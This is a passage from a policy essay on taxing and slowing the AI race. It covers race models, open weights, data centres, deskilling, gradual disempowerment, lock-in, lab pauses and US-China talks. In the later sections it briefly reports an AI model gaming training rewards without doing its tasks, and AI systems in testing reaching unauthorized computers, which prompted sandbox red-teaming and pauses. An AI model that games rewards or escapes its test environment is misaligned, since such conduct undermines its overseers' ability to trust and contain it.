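The tax works only when the chance of losing everything is above 62.5 per cent. At 40 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the corrective tax merely adds a safe equilibrium beside the unsafe one. At 80 per cent, there are two equilibria from the start, and the tax removes the bad one, as it did with the large cars. So a regulator can't tell whether the tax will work just by knowing what kind of game the companies are playing. (Companies that respond to what their rival did in earlier rounds might do better than these simple ones.)

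### Taxing computing power or speed

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing, which a tax would raise, affects competing developers' spending on safety. When the developers are alike, a higher price makes them safer only if performance grows faster with computing than safety does.

Suppose performance grows in proportion to the computing used for it, while safety grows only with the square root of the computing used for it. If a tax makes every laboratory cut its computing for both to a quarter, performance falls to a quarter but safety falls only to a half, so safety per unit of performance doubles. If the two relationships were reversed, safety per unit of performance would halve. A tax on computing could therefore make AI more dangerous, and a government would need to know how both performance and safety respond before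 choosing such a tax.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of AI development directly. Three laboratories divide their computing power among research on more powerful AI, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from AI that can automate programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but moving more slowly gives safety research time to make each later step less dangerous.

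In the main example, the racing laboratories spend half their computing on more powerful AI and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would spend 0.06 per cent of their computing on it, finish in 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 75 per cent figure comes from a published scenario and isn't an estimate. If racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4 per cent.

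Gan doesn't include a tax, but the example implies one. When all three laboratories are racing, one that finishes a month earlier lowers everyone's chance of survival by about 2.75 per cent and reduces its rivals' chances of winning the prize. Together, these effects cost the two rivals about 8 per cent of what one laboratory expects to earn. If one laboratory expected to earn $1 trillion, the corrective tax would start at about $80 billion for each month saved.

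If the laboratories move at the same speed, slowing down keeps raising their joint payoff until the period lasts 69 months, so the tax can't get stuck at a lower peak in that payoff along the way. At 69 months, the tax would have fallen to about 2.7 per cent of expected earnings for each month saved, nearly all of it to offset the incentive to win the prize. However, Gan hasn't proved that the racing equilibrium is the only one, and the example leaves out catastrophic losses to everyone outside the laboratories. The argument also depends on safety research making progress. Without that progress, slower development would only prolong the danger, and a tax on speed would be a mistake.

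In this model, requiring more safety work achieves less than a rule that also limits speed. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its computing for safety instead of 5 per cent, racing laboratories would put all the rest into more powerful AI. The chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the common rule also set their speed. Gan uses this result to criticise the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

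Publishing every finding immediately could replace the tax. No laboratory could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But publication takes time in practice, and companies would have reason to keep some findings private.

### Slowing down without a tax

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms developing AI would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can develop AI at full speed, pause, or keep pace with safety research.

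Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, its rival's lowers them by 10 per cent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms slow to that pace, each gives up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth, but a firm that slows alone gives up 10. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

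| Risk of disaster per year | Which of the two patterns can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or keeping pace |
| Above 10% | Keeping pace |

In the middle range, avoiding the danger is worth the loss firms take by slowing together, but not the larger loss a firm takes by slowing alone. Even above 10 per cent, a firm may race if AI is already too far ahead of safety research, because safety would take too long to catch up.

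Fudenberg and Koh don't consider a tax, but one would run into a problem in their model. When two firms are level, one firm slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival is still just as far ahead of safety research. A tax based on how much danger each firm adds, with the other's speed held fixed, would therefore be zero for both. A small slowdown would give the rival some extra sales, but the rival would gain less than the firm lost. The tax would have to charge for the danger of both firms racing, which neither causes alone.

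The threat of a race can keep both firms slow if each can see what the other is doing. A firm that speeds up secretly gains a lead before its rival responds. If the risk is 6 per cent a year and firms discount future profits at 15 per cent, restraint can last only if each firm discovers the other's progress within about two years. If the risk is 9 per cent, the delay can be about 14 years, because the danger itself makes cheating less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest making restraint easier to sustain by having outside evaluators report on unreleased models, which could shorten the delay.

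### Taxing rivals in other countries

The race models differ in how many outcomes can last and in whether a laboratory that falls behind gets another chance.

| Model | Can more than one outcome last? | Can someone reopen a lost race? |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Yes, if teams know each other's abilities and would rather see a rival win than a disaster | No, the first AI settles it |
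| Han and colleagues | Yes, if the risk of disaster is high enough | No, though developers can change their behaviour in later races |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* | Yes, at risks from 51.5% to 92.1% | No, a company that fails loses everything |
| Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager | They study how one outcome changes with prices | No, there is one contest |
| Gan | Possibly | No, one laboratory wins the prize, or a catastrophe ends it for all |
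| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, at intermediate risks | Yes, a firm can resume after a pause and catch up, but not after a disaster |

If a race happens only once, a tax has to be in place before the race ends. The tax also has to cover every serious competitor, but a government can normally tax only laboratories within its borders. Restraint by one competitor may achieve little. In Gan's example, if one of the three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would still spend 35 per cent of their computing on more powerful AI. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under a rule for all three. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who might respond differently.

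Suppose the two laboratories in the earlier example are in different countries, and each government cares only about its own laboratory. If one government taxes fast development at more than 2, its laboratory slows down and gets nothing while the foreign one gets 3, so neither government wants to start alone. But if both introduce the tax on the same day, each laboratory gets 4, and neither government gains by repealing it. The governments mainly need to agree on a date, and each needs to see that the other has acted.

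The prisoner's dilemma is harder to settle by treaty. Each government could raise its laboratory's payoff from 4 to 5 by secretly exempting it from the tax, so the treaty would need inspections and a penalty of more than 1 for cheating. The other country would have to impose that penalty, perhaps by letting its own laboratory race again.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats states as the competitors and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Each state's choice to race or pause depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI and how uncertain the technology is. If both states prefer a joint pause to racing ahead alone, they are like the governments that only need to agree on a date.

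A government could also use a subsidy, which requires no authority over foreign laboratories. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more concerned often makes everyone less safe. A government would therefore need to know how seriously its own laboratory takes safety compared with foreign ones, and laboratories hoping for the subsidy would have reason to exaggerate their caution.

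## Judging which changes from AI competition could be undone

Most of the race models end when somebody wins or disaster strikes, but real competition in AI also produces changes that would outlast it. If every laboratory slowed down tomorrow, copies of published AI models would still exist, engineers would still know how to build them, and the data centres would still be standing. Some of these changes would be much easier to reverse than others, and a few could not be reversed at all.

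### Copies nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. While a company keeps the weights on its own machines, it can undo many changes to the model. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a version saved three days earlier, changed the training and continued.

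Nobody can recall model weights that are already public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but couldn't delete the ones people had already downloaded, any of which could be used to make more. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy and each is independently 99.9 per cent likely to delete it on request. On average ten copies would survive, and the chance that none would is about one in 22,000.

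The damage can still shrink even though the copies remain. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, software makers can fix the weaknesses that criminals use it to find, and the largest open models need machines that few people own. But the developer would have to pay for the harm by the day of release, because nobody can meter the copies afterwards. Suppose criminals who misuse a model do $2 million of damage a month. If the developer runs the model on its own machines and takes three months to block them, the damage is $6 million. If it publishes the weights and society takes five years to build defences, the damage is $120 million, all of which the developer would owe at release. A thief won't pay for the harm, so to discourage theft of the weights, the government would have to charge companies for weak security before anyone broke in.

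### A lead of about four months

Rivals can also reach the same level by training their own models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and 7 points.

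Four months may understate the lag for some purposes. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of assembling furniture from photographs on which the lag was about seven months. None of these figures measures how soon a particular dangerous ability spreads, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

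Followers don't need as much computation as the leader used. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on the index than xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. By Epoch's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took just over 1 per cent as much computation as training Grok 4, though Epoch calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative. A government can't reverse this kind of spread, because engineers in many countries already have the knowledge. It can only slow the next step, for example by limiting who can buy chips.

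The short lead also weakens a charge on publishing. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each would gain $20 million by publishing. If the second is certain to publish in four months, the first adds only four months of damage by publishing today, so its corrective charge is $8 million. Once the first has published, the second adds no damage and its charge is zero. Both therefore publish, causing $120 million of damage for $40 million of gains. If neither planned to publish, the charge for going first would be $120 million, and neither would publish. Both outcomes remain possible under the correct charge, as they did on the island.

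### Data centres and the chips in them

Data centres are expensive and hard to use for anything else, but they wear out. Large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years, but the buildings and power lines last for decades.

Suppose a data centre earns $3 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. Its chips cost $6 billion and last five years, and the building costs $4 billion and lasts thirty. Ignoring interest, that is $1.2 billion a year for the chips and about $0.13 billion for the building, leaving the owner a profit of about $0.67 billion a year. The effect of an annual tax depends on when the government introduces it.

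| Annual tax | Before construction | While the chips last | When the chips wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | The owner builds | It keeps running | The owner buys new chips |
| $0.7 billion | The owner doesn't build | It keeps running | The owner buys new chips |
| $1 billion | The owner doesn't build | It keeps running | The owner closes it |
| $2.5 billion | The owner doesn't build | The owner closes it | – |

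After five years, most of the investment in this example no longer gives the owner a reason to keep the data centre running, so a tax of $1 billion would appear to fail at first and then work. Only the building gives the owner a lasting reason to continue, and it matters only for taxes between $0.67 billion and $0.8 billion. Sunk investment therefore mainly delays the effect of a tax. Customers who by then couldn't do without the service would be a more lasting obstacle, because the owner could pass the tax on to them.

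Investment by rivals is harder for a single government to influence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China succeeds, its factories will remain after the US changes its export rules.

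### Skills and the people who teach them

People can lose a skill quickly when a machine takes over part of it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the fall. It also didn't test whether the skill came back with practice, which we would need to know to judge whether the loss could be undone.

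Practice can probably restore a skill that someone once had. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that pilots were relying too much on automatic systems. Flying by hand more often takes training time and makes flights slightly less efficient, but the knowledge of how to do it has not been lost.

A skill is much harder to recover once the people who had it have retired. Suppose a profession has 3,000 members who each work for 30 years, so 100 retire and 100 join every year. If employers use AI instead of hiring beginners, 2,000 experienced people are left to teach after ten years, 500 after 25 and none after 30. The American nuclear weapons programme had a similar problem after it stopped making a material called Fogbank. It had kept few records, and most of the staff who understood the process had left. When the programme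 needed Fogbank again in the 2000s, it relearned how to make it, but only after long delays and tens of millions of dollars of extra spending.

Organisations can depend on AI even if their staff could still do the work. A hospital that has rebuilt its appointments, records and staffing around an AI system may have enough skilled people but no procedure for working without it. Regular drills with the system switched off would show how long recovery takes and help staff keep some of their skills. Requiring hospitals to run these drills would be simpler than designing a corrective tax on AI use, which would have to be very well targeted to encourage them.

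### Losing control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that a whole society could become irreversibly dependent on AI. People could lose control of their economy, culture and governments even if no AI rebelled and nobody intended it.

The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they have needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. An institution that treats people badly risks losing what they provide. If AI can provide the same things more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to treat people well, and those that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't. Each company or ministry then has a reason to hand over a little more to AI, even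 if everybody dislikes where this leads.

People can normally use one institution to correct another, as when voters get companies regulated or journalists expose governments. Kulveit and colleagues think this would fail if all the institutions were changing at once. Companies that made their money through AI could spend it on lobbying and media, and a government funded by taxes on those companies would have less need of its citizens' consent. They compare such a government to those of countries that depend on oil revenue, many of which give their citizens little say. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the ability to change course or even to secure what they need to live.

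Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, and its citizens want a reform that would cost $20 billion. They can strike for three months, which would cost the government a quarter of the year's revenue from wages. If all its revenue comes from wages, a strike costs $25 billion and the government gives in. If AI companies provide 40 per cent of the revenue, a strike costs $15 billion and the government refuses. The citizens can force the reform only if wages provide at least 80 per cent of revenue. When wages provide 90 per cent, automating one more job doesn't change the result, so a tax equal to the harm that automating that job does to the citizens' power would be zero. And if a government that no longer fears strikes then bans them, the citizens won't regain their power when the jobs return.

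Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that revenue that doesn't depend on workers need not end popular control if institutions are strong when the money arrives. AI might also help citizens organise. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that personal AI agents could make it easier for very large groups to negotiate with each other, including about external costs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that an AI which faithfully serves its user doesn't solve the problem when the user is a company or ministry under pressure to compete.

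Earlier machines replaced many workers, but they always left work that only people could do. The argument is a forecast about AI that would leave very little such work. Some firms have replaced staff with AI, but they would also do so in a future where people stayed in charge, so this is weak evidence that people will lose control. The forecast implies that these changes would be easiest to reverse while voters can still force a reversal.

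### Keeping the same aims for a million years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a different argument for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that could do essentially all the mental work people do, would allow an institution to pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Past rulers couldn't make their aims last indefinitely, because they died, their successors wanted other things, and later generations reinterpreted what the founders had written. An institution with AGI could store its aims as a working AI as well as in writing, then restart that AI to ask how the aims apply to a new case. Its staff could be AI systems too, which it could compare with stored originals and reset if they had changed. Keeping copies of these systems in many places would protect them against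 local disasters. If the institution were also stronger than everyone else combined, no outsider could overthrow it.

Copying can make a digital record of an AI system's aims very durable. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption every day, a single copy has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through a year unchanged. With fifteen copies, restored every night to whatever most of them contain, the aims change only if at least eight copies go wrong on the same day. The chance of that happening even once in a million years is about 0.02 per cent.

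This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, like the pumps in the power plant example. If a hidden flaw had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of affecting all fifteen at once, the chance of this happening within 700 years would be just over half. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that large software systems and organisations tend to decay as they age, because they become harder to adapt to new conditions. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AGI to overcome such decay, but nobody has tested this on anything that has to make decisions for even a century.

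They state that their argument requires an AI that reliably pursues its given aims, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and a single institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power. They claim that lock-in would then be feasible, but we can infer little from that about how likely it is. An institution could also use the same methods to preserve a rule that its other rules must change when people vote to change them.

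If someone did create such an institution without that rule, only a stronger force could undo it. A tax could not help, because the institution would control tax collection. Any remedy has to come earlier, while several governments and companies still share power and can restrain each other. Whether the companies will restrain each other depends partly on how they usually act when safety and speed conflict.

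### A dropped pledge and three pauses

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

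Critics saw this as the end of an experiment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had given up on restricting itself in any important way, though he granted that the company had reserved the right to change its policy. The new version relies more on openness, through a published safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders sometimes review.

But laboratories then paused more visibly than they ever had under the old pledge. The pauses came after AI systems in testing or training had gained access to computers they were not supposed to reach.

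| Company | What it paused | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | It restarted training but kept many tasks on hold until they met new security rules |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Most of the training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | It resumed training on 1 October |

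OpenAI said its first pause in AI training lasted two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and in August it said that a significant number of tasks were still waiting. The next month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. A company can undo a decision to withhold a model by releasing it later.

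The companies used these pauses for repairs. Anthropic told Axios that it had needed time to install live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it tests models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments, fixed the flaws they found, and decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

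The pauses were also short compared with the lead they put at risk. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is 9 per cent of a four-month lead over open models. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted 25 days, or about a fifth of that lead, and the first stopped only some of the training. The lead over other closed laboratories may be much shorter, but both companies resumed competing without any obvious loss of position. A six-month pause would be a much harder test of whether a company can pause without falling behind.

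Some pauses even help a company compete. In April 2026, before the incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month because faults were appearing faster than its reviewers could handle them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Training a model on broken tasks wastes money and teaches it bad habits, so a purely self-interested company might have done the same.

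So the pauses are better evidence of short interruptions than of a reversible race. As with the bombing of Japanese cities, a brief shock ended and the old pattern returned. The pauses show that laboratories can stop large training runs on short notice and restart them, which any agreement to slow down would require. But they are not evidence that a laboratory will stay slow while a rival pulls ahead, or that rivals will slow down in response. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause, but each company was responding to its own incidents.

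Anthropic similarly separates pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which needs governments and competitors to act together. It says it has done the first and wants "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the second.

The dropped pledge matters more for that second kind. In the earlier example of two laboratories that would both prefer to be careful, each gains from being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A pledge to pause could have raised that confidence, but a two-week pause after an accident gives rivals little reason to expect restraint next time. The text of the pledge would be easy to restore. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But competitors who have seen a company drop a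 promise may not rely on it again, so their confidence would take longer to restore.

Part of the original norm, the practice of writing safety plans, has become harder to abandon. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can rewrite its own policy in a day, but it can't repeal a law that requires it to publish one. These laws do much less to protect the promise to stop development.

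### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A lasting slowdown would also need the United States and China, the two leading countries, to take part. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

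Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control.

Keeping a person in charge of military decisions preserves an option when losing it could be worst. A promise to do this would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a human order looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. A warning channel is easier to verify, since each side will notice if the other fails to use it after an obvious incident. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not slow the development that makes accidents more serious.

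Other news that week suggested more competition. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and China objected. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two governments are therefore discussing accidents, testing and weapons, but their agreement does not cover how fast they race to develop AI.

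### The taxes governments are considering

Politicians have begun to propose taxes on AI, mainly to raise money and protect workers. A bill in the US Congress would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The British Treasury is studying taxes on owning or running AI systems and on services that robots perform, but has made no decision (Okaz, *هل تدفع الروبوتات الضرائب؟*, citing the Telegraph). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options for American cities, states and the federal government, ten of them for data centres.

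These taxes could help with the changes that are easiest to reverse. A charge on a data centre's electricity or water can reduce the harm to its neighbours for as long as it operates, and the owner will consider the charge again when the chips wear out. The government could also use money for people who lose their jobs to keep some of them in their profession long enough to teach others.

Published model weights limit what a token tax can do. Suppose a company charges $10 to process a million tokens, and a customer could run an open model privately for $12. A $3 tax would lead the customer to switch to the open model, where the government can't easily count tokens. The tax would then raise nothing from that customer, and nobody would be watching for misuse. A government could tax computing hardware instead, but a customer who already owned enough of it would pay nothing more.

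A tax can also make a change harder to reverse. A town that pays for its schools with property tax from a data centre has a reason to keep the data centre open, even if the water it uses later becomes scarce. The town could reduce this dependence by spending the money on one-off projects, such as a new water main, and paying its teachers from taxes it would still collect if the data centre closed.
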